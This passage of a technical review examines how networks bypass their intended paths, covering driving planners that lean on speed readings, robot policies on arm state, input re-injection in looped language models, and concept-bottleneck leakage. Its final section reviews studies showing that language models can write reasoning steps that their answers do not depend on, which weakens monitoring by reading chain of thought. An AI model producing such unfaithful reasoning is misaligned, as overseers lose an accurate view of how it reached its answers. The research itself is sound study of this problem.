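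These results suggest that VAD's planning module largely bypassed the camera processing, but they do not show which entry point for the motion data was responsible. No camera-based planner received motion data only in the planning module, and the planner in the blanking test received it at both points.

### Why recorded drives reward the shortcut

A test on recorded drives is open-loop, meaning the network's plans never affect what happens next. At each moment the network receives images and motion data from the human's drive, and its plan is compared with what the human did. Suppose a traffic light turns red. The driver sees it and starts to brake, and half a second later the car's deceleration is enough to predict that it will stop. A network that simply extends this motion scores well without detecting the light. If the same network were driving, it would have no human braking to extend,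 so the car would not brake for the light.

The recording also doesn't show the consequences of mistakes. Each plan starts from the human driver's position, however bad the previous plan was, so errors cannot build up.

Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data and 87% of the test cases consist of driving straight ahead, which requires little besides continuing the current motion. This imbalance can make better perception look harmful. When they trained BEV-Planner to recognise the road layout as well, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. The overall rate got worse because straight roads were so much more common.

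Li and colleagues therefore added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. The network without cameras crossed it 2.9% of the time, compared with 1.6% for UniAD with motion data at both points, so the cameras had contributed something the usual scores did not capture. The new measure can also mislead. When the researchers set VAD's speed reading to zero, the planner stayed almost still and crossed the edge half as often.

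Closed-loop tests avoid some of these problems. A simulator carries out the network's decisions, which affect the next images and speed readings. Codevilla and colleagues observed the inertia problem in these tests.

### Two branches in AdaptiveAD

In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (AAAI 2026), Tang, Feng and colleagues agree that the recorded data encourage the shortcut but consider early fusion its root cause. They argue that rebalancing the data or randomly dropping inputs treats only the symptoms, because motion data can still flow from the BEV stage to the planning module.

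The planner AdaptiveAD has two branches that share an image backbone. One builds its bird's-eye view without motion data, recognises vehicles and the road layout, and makes a planning decision. The other includes motion data in its bird's-eye view and only plans. A final module combines the two decisions, starting from a summary of the first branch's features. Those features are therefore mixed with motion data only near the end of the network.

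The paper's ablations add the components one at a time:

| Version | Error (metres) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| One branch, with motion data | 0.57 | 0.22% |
| Two branches | 0.62 | 0.15% |
| + scene-only branch learns to imitate the other's features | 0.58 | 0.08% |
| + merging starts from scene features | 0.52 | 0.12% |
| + extra mapping task | 0.47 | 0.12% |

Splitting the network reduced collisions by about a third but made the planned paths less accurate. Tang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to motion blur, because the scene-only branch cannot correct for the car's movement between images. The imitation step was meant to fix this. All the final gain in accuracy came from the components added after the split.

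The complete system had an error of 0.47 metres and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.28% for a retrained VAD. On turns, it reduced the error from 0.91 to 0.63 metres. Tang and colleagues call this accuracy a new state of the art. The network without cameras had a lower error, 0.35 metres, on the same benchmark, though the two papers' evaluations may differ in detail. A low error on nuScenes is therefore weak evidence that a planner uses its cameras.

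Changing the speed reading is a better test of what the planner depends on. Both papers tried this while leaving the images unchanged, and the table gives the resulting errors in metres:

| Speed reading | VAD, tested by Li and colleagues | VAD, tested by Tang and colleagues | AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Zero | 6.16 | 5.54 | 4.08 |
| Half | 3.19 | 3.05 | 2.41 |
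| One and a half times | 3.20 | 3.22 | 2.74 |
| 100 metres per second | 208 | 14.93 | 5.06 |

In both versions of VAD, halving the speed reading or raising it by 50% caused about half as much error as setting it to zero. The planned distance was therefore roughly proportional to the speed reading.

The two versions probably received the altered speed at different depths. Li and colleagues report identical detection scores at every speed, which suggests that they altered only the speed sent to the planning module. Tang and colleagues say that motion data enters VAD through the BEV stage. If both inferences are right, VAD followed the speed just as closely whether it entered early or late. The versions differed greatly only at 100 metres per second, perhaps because the extra layers limited the effect of an extreme value.

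AdaptiveAD depended on speed somewhat less than VAD did. Setting the speed to zero added 3.6 metres to AdaptiveAD's error and 4.9 metres to VAD's, but both errors became about nine times as large.

In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator test, AdaptiveAD completed 19.2% of its drives successfully and VAD 16.9%. When the speed input was set to zero, these rates fell to 5.8% and 3.5%. Some loss is reasonable, but AdaptiveAD evidently still relied heavily on speed.

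None of these experiments changes only the layer where the motion data enters. The ablations also omit the speed test, so AdaptiveAD's lower dependence could come from merging late, from having a branch without motion data, or from the extra training tasks.

### A robot arm at a new table height

For a robot arm, the side information is its proprioceptive state, such as its joint angles, the position of its hand and how far its gripper is open. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) showed how a robot can use this state in place of some of what it should learn to see. The robot was trained on human demonstrations of putting a pen in a holder, always on a table 80 cm high. Because the table height never changed, the position of the hand gave its exact height above the table, so the model did not have to judge this height from its cameras.

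The researchers fine-tuned π0, a pretrained robot model, on these demonstrations. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at a table height of 80 cm and in none of 60 attempts at 72 or 90 cm. When the researchers shifted the hand's reported height to match the new table, the model succeeded in all 60. The shift corrected only the state input, so the original failures came from how the model used that input, not from an inability to recognise the pen. A model trained with the same cameras but without the state input succeeded in 47 of the 60 attempts.

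Across several tasks, removing the state input raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions. These figures also depend on how the robot moves and what its cameras can see.

The successful models output hand movements relative to the hand's current position. State-free models that output absolute positions or changes in joint angles also scored 100% at the original table height, but 0% at new heights and positions. If the hand is in the same place relative to the table, a wrist camera records the same picture at any height, and the same relative movement is correct. But the joint changes that produce this movement depend on the arm's posture, which a state-free model does not receive as input.

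For some tasks, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the ordinary wrist camera with two wide-angle ones. In the pen task, this raised the state-free model's success from 87% to 98% at new heights and from 27% to 58% at new horizontal positions. (The 87% appears to describe the same set-up as the 47 successes in 60 attempts, which is 78%.) The model that received the state still scored 0% on both, even with the wide-angle cameras. In two harder tasks, which used ordinary wrist cameras, removing the state raised success at shifted positions from 18% to 83% for folding a shirt and from 12% to 78% for fetching a bottle from a refrigerator.

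The fixed overhead camera provided a similar shortcut. At a table height of 100 cm, the state-free model scored 0% with this camera and 100% without it. An overhead image shows where things are in the room as well as where they are relative to the hand, so even without the side input, the model could get the same misleading cue from its main input.

At the trained positions, models with and without the state did about equally well. Both scored 100% on three of the five tasks, and they differed by about three percentage points on the other two, so an ordinary test would not have revealed a problem. The study only compared models with and without the state, so it cannot show whether a different injection depth would have reduced the harm.

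### Moving the arm's state to another layer

Many current robot models have two main parts. A vision-language model (VLM), pretrained on images and text, processes the camera images and the instruction, and an action head turns the result into movements. Engineers can inject the arm's state early, into the VLM, or late, into the action head.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Think Proprioceptively*, compared these options in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts chains of five tasks. The score is the average number of consecutive tasks it completes. They kept the backbone, data and training budget the same:

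| How the state enters | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No state | 4.44 |
| Action head, through a small learned module | 4.44 |
| VLM, through a small learned module | 4.15 |
| VLM, as items from its existing vocabulary | 4.48 |

Late injection was no better than omitting the state. Early injection was worse than omitting it when a learned module encoded the numbers, possibly because the module gave the VLM inputs unlike those in its pretraining data. Early injection was slightly better when the researchers divided each measurement into 256 ranges and represented each range by an existing vocabulary item. That advantage is close to the noise, since another table in the paper gives 4.45 for what appears to be the same design. The difference between the two early versions is much larger, at 0.33, so encoding mattered more than entry point here.

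The full system, ThinkProprio, instead uses the state to help choose which image patches the VLM processes. The state and the instruction each select the patches that seem relevant. The instruction tends to select the objects it mentions, and the state selects areas around the gripper. With about 12 of 100 patches remaining, the robot completed 4.52 tasks on average. The state helps direct the visual computation in this system, rather than only providing another route to the answer. Wang and colleagues did not test the system with false state readings, so the result does not show whether this design prevents a shortcut.

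A larger comparison appeared in August 2026. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, tested five ways of adding the state to π0.5, a successor to π0. They used 45 short tasks in simulated kitchens, such as moving an object or turning a knob, and 20 composite tasks that join two or three steps. A frame is one reading of the state. The table gives success rates in per cent:

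| Entry point | Short tasks, 1 frame | Composite tasks, 1 frame | Composite tasks, 8 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state | 54.6 | 28.4 | – |
| VLM, as text | 57.7 | – | – |
| VLM, as continuous values | 56.8 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
| Action head, as extra inputs | 55.7 | 28.2 | 39.0 |
| Separate state network linked to the action head | 57.6 | 25.8 | 28.0 |
| Adjustment of the action head's features | 57.6 | 27.8 | 32.2 |

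On the short tasks, all five methods did slightly better than no state, but only the text version had a confidence interval that excluded zero. Text had an advantage because π0.5 took its state as text before these experiments. The best method varied with the task type. Text was best for moving objects, at 68.7% against 61.7% without state, while continuous values in the VLM were best for doors and drawers.

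On the composite tasks, a single frame helped when it entered the VLM. It made almost no difference in the action head, as in CALVIN. With eight frames, the action head was the better entry point, and the model scored 39.0%. A model that received eight copies of the current frame scored 30.8%, so the extra inputs alone do not explain the gain.

In a task where the robot had to place two items and then close a cabinet, the history helped mainly with the last step. With one frame, the robot placed both items in 64% of attempts and went on to close the cabinet in 30%. With eight frames, these rates were 68% and 56%. Recent movement probably helps indicate which step the robot has just finished, which may be hard to tell from a single image. Zhao and colleagues note that history can also encourage a model to copy its own recent movements instead of attending to the scene. Their composite tests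 could miss this problem because they used the same kinds of tasks as training.

Zhao and colleagues also switched the state off in trained models and compared the resulting change in output with the remaining gap between the model's movement and the expert's. With one frame, the change was 30% as large as the gap when the state entered the VLM and 17% when it entered the action head. A single frame therefore had less influence when injected late, the reverse of the result in the small linear example. One likely reason is that π0.5 was already trained to use images before this experiment. With eight frames in the action head, the figure rose to 38%.

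These rankings are tentative. Most scores come from a single training run, and each composite score is based on 500 attempts, so chance alone could move it by about four points either way. The methods also add between zero and 199 million new weights. Even the most similar early and late methods, continuous values in the VLM and extra inputs in the action head, differ in width and in the path the state takes through the model.

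### Why the studies disagree

The five studies varied different things, and only the last two compared entry points directly:

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, driving | Motion data absent, in the BEV stage, or there and in the planning module | Each planner's basic design, recordings, scoring | Error fell with each added entry point; with both, blank images raised it only slightly |
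| Tang and colleagues, driving | One branch or two, then several training additions | Dataset, shared image backbone | Fewer collisions after the split; less dependence on speed in the full system |
| Zhao, Lu and colleagues, robot arms | State present or absent; cameras and action format in separate tests | Base model and demonstrations | No difference at trained positions, large gains without state at new ones |
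| Wang and colleagues, robot arms | Entry point and encoding | Backbone, data, training budget | Late injection matched no state; early results depended on encoding |
| Zhao, Chen and colleagues, robot arms | Five entry methods and length of history | Pretrained model, data, action format | On composite tasks, one frame worked best early and eight frames late |

Much of the disagreement among the robot studies comes from differences in their tests. According to Wang and colleagues, π0 receives the state in its action head, the same entry point that made no difference in their own experiment. In the state-free study, removing the state from π0 also made no difference at the trained table height, but using the state hurt performance when the researchers changed the height. Neither of the two comparisons of entry points included tests with a moved table or false state readings, so they measured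 how useful the state was on familiar kinds of task, not how badly the model would do if the state became misleading. If a model with late injection performs as well as one with no state, it may be ignoring the state or relying on it heavily.

How well the side input predicts the correct output also matters, and this differs between cars and robot arms. On nuScenes, motion data alone was as accurate as motion data with cameras, so the cameras could add almost nothing to the usual score. An arm's state does not show where someone has left a pen, so the robot still needs its cameras to find it. The state can replace only part of the visual work, such as judging the height of the table. With the table at 80 cm in every demonstration, the state could replace that part completely. This resembles the linear example with a correlation of 1, in which the backbone never took over.

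More varied demonstrations should weaken such a cue, but Zhao, Lu and colleagues trained at heights from 75 to 84 cm and got only 12% success at 72 and 90 cm. Both test heights were outside the training range, so the variation may have been too small, and the result does not rule out varied data as a solution.

The length of the side input's branch helps explain the apparent conflict between the driving research and the linear theory, which use "early" differently. In the theory, early fusion happens in the first layer. In VAD, the motion data enters at the BEV encoder, after the image backbone, according to an appendix to the preprint of the AdaptiveAD paper, *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025). The images have therefore passed through a deep network before they are combined with the speed, which has passed only through a small encoding module. This is much closer to the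 linear example of a side input with a short branch than to fusion in the first layer, so VAD's reliance on speed does not contradict the theory. AdaptiveAD's improvement does not show that late fusion is better in general, because its main change was to give the planner a branch that has to work without motion data.

No study has yet isolated the effect of branch length. That would require training the same planner several times, with the speed entering at a different layer each time, and testing each version with both true and false speed readings. The five-method robot study came closest to this training comparison, but its entry points also differed in other ways. It also tested the models by switching the state off, which is a milder test than making the state point to the wrong action.

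## Re-injecting the input into looped networks

The driving and robot models in the last section receive an extra input alongside their images. Some looped language models receive only text, but take it in again many times before producing an answer. A looped network applies the same block of layers repeatedly to a running state, instead of passing it once through a stack of different layers. Looping makes a network deeper without adding weights, and its designers hope the extra steps will help with problems that need several steps of reasoning.

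Most looped language models follow one of two designs from 2025. Huginn has two layers that run once at the start (the prelude), a repeated core of four layers, and two layers that run once at the end (the coda). It injects the input again each time the core runs. Ouro runs all 48 of its layers four times and receives the input only at the start.

### The update with and without injection

Let $x$ be the text, $e = P(x)$ the prelude's encoding of it, $z_t$ the state after $t$ steps and $R$ the repeated core. Without injection, the state starts at $z_0 = e$ and the update is

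$$z_{t+1} = R(z_t).$$

With injection, it is

$$z_{t+1} = R\big(W(z_t, e)\big),$$

where $W$ combines the state with the encoding, either by adding them or, as in Huginn, through a learned linear map. After the last step, the coda turns the state into a prediction.

Without injection, the input affects only the starting state, so any information about it that later steps need has to survive every pass through the core. Suppose the state is a single number and each step halves it. After 16 steps, inputs of 1 and 3 lead to states of about 0.00002 and 0.00005, a difference so small that the coda could hardly use it. If each step also adds the input, so that $z_{t+1} = 0.5z_t + x$, the states settle near 2 and 6. More generally, if an update brings different states closer together by a fixed proportion at each step, every input ends at the same point unless it is injected, in which case the end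 point can depend on the input.

The core has to damp the state it carries over from each step, because injection alone doesn't keep the state within bounds. If each step multiplied the state by 1.5 instead of halving it, the state would grow more than 600-fold in 16 steps, with or without injection.

With damping, the state needs to retain very little information. In the example, half of the settled value comes from the latest copy of the input and another quarter from the copy before it. A network trained this way can recompute what it needs from the input at each step, so training does little to make it store information for long. That could be a disadvantage for problems whose intermediate results take many steps to compute.

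### Training with and without injection

In one comparison, the model without injection failed to train. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, studied looped models that all execute 20 layers for each token (a word or piece of a word), however few of those layers are distinct. As a side experiment, they trained several versions of a small model whose four-layer core runs four times:

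| How the input enters the loop | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Learned linear map | 2.793 |
| Learned linear map, random starting state | 2.804 |
| Addition | 2.797 |
| No injection | 7.400 |

A loss of 2.793 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 16 tokens, and a loss of 7.400 to choosing among about 1,600. Schwethelm and colleagues conclude that some form of injection is essential at this scale, but they tested only one configuration. Depth alone can't explain the failure, since their ordinary 20-layer network trained well without injection. Runaway growth of the state is also an unlikely cause, because these models rescale the state after every pass. The researchers tuned the learning rates on models with injection, and those rates may not have suited the version without it.

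Much larger models did train without injection. In the first part of *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (2026), Huang, Shi and colleagues compared models with 730 million weights, trained on 336 billion tokens. Their "middle loop" has eight prelude layers, a 12-layer core that runs eight times and eight coda layers. They also tested a full-stack loop like Ouro's, with and without a fresh copy of the raw text encoding at each pass. The table gives scores in per cent for the middle loop and the change in points for both designs:

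| Benchmark | Middle loop, no injection | Middle loop, injection | Change | Change in full-stack loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH-CoT (varied reasoning, with worked examples) | 48.3 | 54.9 | +6.6 | +1.8 |
| HumanEval+ (code from a specification) | 28.7 | 34.2 | +5.5 | +2.4 |
| MBPP+ (code from a specification) | 43.1 | 47.4 | +4.2 | +4.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 47.3 | 49.8 | +2.5 | +1.8 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 39.0 | 40.4 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
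| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 28.6 | 29.4 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.0 | 59.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 32.8 | 29.2 | −3.6 | −1.6 |

Two other benchmarks changed by less than a point in either design. Huang and colleagues conclude that injection mainly helps with tasks that depend on information in the prompt. The gains on code and BBH-CoT fit this conclusion, but scores on DROP, where the answer depends on a supplied passage, improved only slightly. GSM8K questions also contain the numbers needed to solve them, but the middle loop did worse on that benchmark.

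The reported loss on multi-step quantitative reasoning appears in the middle-loop results, but it is weak evidence of a general decline. The drop on MATH500 was 18 of 500 problems. If the two models made their errors independently, the standard error of the score difference would be about 2.9 points on MATH500 and 1.9 on GSM8K, so neither drop is far outside what chance could produce. The GSM8K score rose slightly in the full-stack loop. Huang and colleagues used only one random seed per setting for each version, as far as they report, and they list repeated runs as future work.

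Injection may keep pulling the state back towards the original text when a calculation needs it to move away, but the experiments did not test this explanation. The loop's position mattered more for mathematics. Moving from the full-stack loop to the middle loop raised the MATH500 score by 12 points without injection and by 10 points with it.

These models and the one that failed to train differ in size, training data, optimiser, core depth and treatment of the state between passes. Any of these differences could explain why one needed injection and the others did not. Looping alone evidently does not make injection necessary.

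How the network combines the input with its state also matters. Huang and colleagues point out that the state can contain a component in the same direction as the injected input. If the input contributes 1 in that direction, an old-state contribution of −0.8 reduces the total to 0.2, while one of +0.8 raises it to 1.8. They remove this component from the old state before adding the input, so each step receives the input at the same strength. Across models with 100 million to 1.6 billion weights, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.3% to 1.4% compared with the best existing scheme. Every model in that comparison injected the input in some form, so the results do not show how much injection itself contributed.

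### Adding injection to a pretrained model

Injection made little difference when researchers added loops to networks already trained without them. In *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (November 2026), Berghaus, Zela and colleagues took pretrained decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. They looped roughly the middle third of the layers up to four times and fine-tuned the result. Looping itself raised the accuracy of the three networks that process text in both directions by 10 to 15 points on problems with more statements than any in training.

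The researchers then tried six ways of injecting the input on up to five models, with three training runs each. Compared with the same loop without injection, average accuracy over four test sets changed by between −0.55 and +0.45 points, which is smaller than the variation of about 0.65 points between repeated runs of the plain loop. Changes were larger on individual groups of tests, including a 2.4-point loss on longer reasoning problems for one model, but no gain was consistent across models.

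Berghaus and colleagues also switched off the injection in two of the models after training. Accuracy fell by at most 0.33 points and sometimes rose, so these networks made almost no use of this extra route from the input.

Their loop already preserves much of the input. With four passes, each update keeps three-quarters of the old state and replaces a quarter with the core's output:

$$h_{k+1} = \tfrac{3}{4}h_k + \tfrac{1}{4}G(h_k).$$

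This carries forward $(3/4)^4$, or 32%, of the starting state, even before counting the skip connections inside the core $G$. Berghaus and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the state's cosine similarity to the starting encoding falls to between 0.71 and 0.78 (1 would mean the same direction). But at a similarity of 0.78, about 60% of the state's squared length is still in the original direction. Their stronger evidence comes from a version that replaces the whole state at each pass. One model then lost 2.6 points, and injection recovered less than one point.

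### Swapping the input partway through

Accuracy does not show whether a looped network stores its intermediate results or keeps recomputing them. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested this on the released Huginn model by changing the injected input while the loop was running. They used three pairs of equal-length prompts that differed in one word. Huginn began with one prompt, and from a chosen step onwards they injected the encoding of the other, leaving the state untouched. They ran each pair in both directions and started the swap at several steps, for 30 configurations in total.

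Swapping the prompt partway through the loop changed the final output to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when only the last four of 16 steps received the new input. This is evidence against the state working as a memory, which should have kept the old answer after a late swap. Wang and Reid tracked the change with a lens, a method that estimates from the state at a given step how highly each word would rank in the output. The old answer lost its high rank within about two steps of the swap, and the new one came close to first place within about four.

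The single-number example behaves much the same way. If the state has settled at 2 for an input of 1 and the input then changes to 3, the next four states are 4, 5, 5.5 and 5.75. The state has covered 94% of the distance to its new end point, although nothing removed the old value directly.

Wang and Reid also weakened the injected signal instead of replacing it. At a quarter of its normal strength or less, the model did not recover its usual next word on any of eight prompts, even when they weakened the signal only in the last four steps. At three-quarters strength, it recovered that word on at least seven. When they removed the signal after eight steps, the correct answer's typical rank fell from 11 to 2,749 in one step and then to chance. As with blanking a camera image, a failure may only mean that the altered input was unfamiliar to the model, whereas the swap always supplied a normal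 encoding.

### Were the earlier steps bypassed?

The last four steps were enough to produce the new answer, so the model did not need an answer stored by the first twelve. However, the paired prompts differed by only one word, so the old state could still have held useful information about the rest of the sentence. The experiment shows that Huginn recomputed what depended on the changed word, but it does not show that Huginn could have discarded the whole state.

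The problems may also have needed only a few steps. When a prompt asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, Wang and Reid could read "Tokyo" from the state after two or three steps of an ordinary run, and the later steps kept it there. A stronger test would use problems that Huginn can solve in 16 steps but not in four. If a late swap still produced the new answer, that would mean the old state had contributed something useful, while a failure would mean the earlier steps had done computation that the last four could not repeat.

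Huginn's training also favours a loop that can recover from a wrong state. Each run starts from a random state and lasts a varying number of steps, and the error signal travels back through only the last few. As Huang and colleagues explain in their second part, a loop that converges reaches an end point that depends on the input, not the path taken. The state left by an earlier prompt may therefore act as just another starting point.

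Stopping the error signal early can make each repetition less useful. When Schwethelm and colleagues sent the signal back through only the last half of the steps, a core that ran four times was equivalent to about 1.7 separate cores, compared with 1.9 when the signal reached every step. They suggest that the early steps no longer received an accurate learning signal.

Other interventions support the idea that Huginn regenerates its answer. Wang and Reid removed the ten directions that best described the words represented in its state. Removing them around the twelfth step left 27 of 28 correct answers intact, while removing them near the end left none. In Ouro, which has no injection, a similar removal in the second of four loops left only 6 of 42 correct answers intact. This is consistent with Ouro having to carry information that Huginn can get again from the input, but the models also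 differ in size, core depth and training.

Wang and Reid also caution that their comparison does not establish whether looped networks should use injection, and they call for matched models trained with and without it. Huang and colleagues trained such pairs and compared their accuracy, but did not report swap tests on them.

### How this differs from side information

A driving network can predict the pedal from the speed reading without using the camera. The signal injected into Huginn, by contrast, encodes the text that the model is supposed to use. Heavy reliance on this signal therefore does not show that the model is ignoring the evidence, and blanking the signal cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended computation.

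A copy of the input injected four steps before the end still passes through the four-layer core four times and then through the coda. It can make the earlier repetitions unnecessary, but it does not bypass the backbone by the definition used for the driving network. A copy injected immediately before the output would skip the core altogether.

Sharing weights provides some further protection. The useless layers in Alain and Bengio's 128-layer network had their own weights, but Huginn's early and late steps share theirs, so training the late steps also trains the early ones. Huginn can still fail to learn how to build on a result over many steps, and a network with that weakness could answer short problems correctly.

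## Concept layers and written reasoning as paths a model can bypass

Engineers sometimes choose the intended path through a model so that people can inspect it. For example, an image classifier may have to list a bird's visible features before it names the species, or a language model may have to write out its reasoning before it answers. People can learn how the model reached its output from these intermediate results only if the output depends on them, but both designs often leave the model another route.

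### Predicting concepts before the label

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A deep network, the concept predictor, turns an image $x$ into scores for named concepts $c$, such as "black wings". A label predictor, often a single linear layer, then computes the species $y$ from those scores. Each training image is labeled with both its concepts and its species. A user who notices a wrong score can overwrite it, and the label predictor will compute a new answer. Researchers call this an intervention, and it also tests what the label depends on. If correcting the concepts doesn't improve the label, the model was probably getting its answer some other way.

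Concept scores can carry hidden information, a problem known as leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cannot distinguish cats from dogs because both animals have both. A concept predictor trained together with the label predictor might score fur at 0.9 and tail at 0.8 for a cat, and the reverse for a dog. The scores look correct for either animal, but the label predictor can use their order to identify the species.

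Havasi and colleagues measured the effect using photographs of 200 bird species and 112 concepts. The weight in the table sets how much concept errors count relative to species errors during joint training.

| What the label predictor receives | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, concept weight 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Scores, concept weight 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Scores, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
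| Yes-or-no concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, each predicted using the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

At the lowest weight, the model almost never got every concept right but still identified most of the birds. Getting every concept right is a strict measure, since a model with 94% accuracy on each concept and independent errors would also do so only about 0.1% of the time. The interventions are stronger evidence of leakage. Supplying correct concepts to the jointly trained models made their species predictions worse because it overwrote the hidden information, while the same corrections improved the yes-or-no models.

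### A side channel into the label predictor

The 112 concepts were enough to identify the species, but most concept lists are incomplete. For example, a model without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognise reptiles (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*). Engineers therefore often add a side channel, a set of unlabelled values that the network computes from the image and passes to the label predictor along with the concepts.

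This is late injection of side information because the extra values enter after the stage that people inspect. The side channel is easier to use than the path through the concepts because its values only have to help predict the label, while the concepts also have to match human annotations. Its branch is not necessarily shorter, since one deep network can compute both the concepts and the extra values. If the side channel reduces the label error first, it can leave little gradient to train the label predictor's weights on the concepts. The concept scores can still be accurate because they have their own loss, so a user may see correct concepts that contribute little to the answer.

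To find out how much a model needs its side channel, Havasi and colleagues defined a completeness score,

$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)},$$

which is the information the concepts give about the label, as a share of what the concepts and image give together. Identifying one of four equally likely species takes two bits. If the concepts only narrow the choice to two species, they supply one bit and $C$ is 0.5. To estimate the score, the researchers trained a small network to guess the side channel's values from the concepts and used those guesses in place of the real values.

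Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, object that this score can be high even when a model relies heavily on its side channel. Suppose the side channel duplicates the concepts and the label predictor uses only the duplicate. The small network can then guess the duplicate perfectly, and $C$ is 1. Debot and Marra instead replace the side channel with values that don't depend on the image, and count how often the prediction stays the same. In this example, many predictions would change. (The count needs a baseline, because two unrelated predictions agree about half the time when there are two equally common labels.)

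Models trained only for accuracy scored low on this test. Some used the side channel even when the concepts contained all the information the task required and the label predictor was powerful enough to use it. On photographs of faces, most of the reliance on the side channel was avoidable. Penalizing its use moved much of a linear label predictor's weight back to the concepts and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

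Heavy use of the side channel can also reflect a weak label predictor. If the label is the exclusive-or of two concepts, a linear layer cannot compute it from the concepts alone. The side channel can supply the values "first but not second" and "second but not first", which the linear layer can add to get the label.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a side channel need not make interventions useless. A model with 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled values identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for a model with only the concepts. The two models' concept scores were about equally accurate. With ordinary training, the model with the large side channel hardly responded to corrected concepts, but it responded well when trained with an extra loss term that measures the label error when the correct concepts are filled in. With this term, about 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs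 for each species matched those of the concept-only model, compared with 2.0 without it.

The side-channel models of Havasi and colleagues also responded to interventions, and their label predictors had received the correct concepts during training. Whether a side channel displaces the concepts evidently depends on the values the label predictor receives in training as well as on how late the channel enters.

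Debot and Marra note that a model that responds to corrections may still get much of its answer from outside the concepts. In the bird example, the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy came from information that the 22 concepts did not capture. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts then explain only part of the prediction, but prefers a partial explanation to a large loss of accuracy.

Interventions can also fail because the side channel holds a copy of the concept that the user corrects. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) addresses this by modelling the statistical links between the concepts and the side channel, so that correcting a concept also changes the related side-channel values.

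Designers of language models with concept layers face the same choice. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the layer splits the model's internal state into known concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. The remainder is whatever the concepts don't reconstruct, so the three parts always add up to the original state and the layer doesn't restrict what passes through it. The developers kept the remainder. Removing it forced every prediction through the concepts but reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for passages, from about 36% to 31%.

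Guide Labs reports that in *Steerling-8B*, another model with a remainder, over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. This figure does not measure how often the answer would change without the remainder, because even a small contribution can decide between two words with nearly equal scores.

### Written reasoning beside the question

A chain of thought is the series of steps that a language model writes before its answer. Some researchers propose monitoring models by reading these steps. But when the model produces its answer, its attention layers can access both the question and the steps. The question is therefore always available as a side channel, so the model can write sensible steps without using them to reach its answer.

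Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting an error or replacing some of its steps. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which models could still reach the correct answer after such changes.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In school mathematics problems they changed a number or an operation, and in the other tests they inserted a misleading statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer, with its ordinary accuracy in brackets.

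| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Varied reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Jia and Mu conclude that written steps have more influence when a question is harder for the model. The DeepSeek model, which was trained specifically for reasoning, usually recovered from the errors. All three models are small, and the study did not test whether the pattern holds for much larger ones.

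The size of the differences depends on the scoring. Two people who checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations found that it had followed the error in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the automatic scoring. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the tests stayed the same. It was much less certain whether a recovering model had silently ignored the error or explicitly corrected it. The share counted as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that judged the cases.

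The type of error also mattered on multi-step arithmetic, where Gemma followed 64.5% of altered numbers but only 18.6% of misleading statements. That gap is larger than the study's overall result suggests, since Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to task difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of error. A misleading statement may simply be easier to disregard in a calculation, even when Gemma is using its written steps.

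The format of written reasoning can also hide its influence on the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models with 3 to 32 billion weights tend to follow an explicit final line such as "The answer is 12". If an experimenter corrupts an earlier step but leaves this line in place, the answer may stay the same even though the model used that step to work out the line.

### Changing the words or the activations

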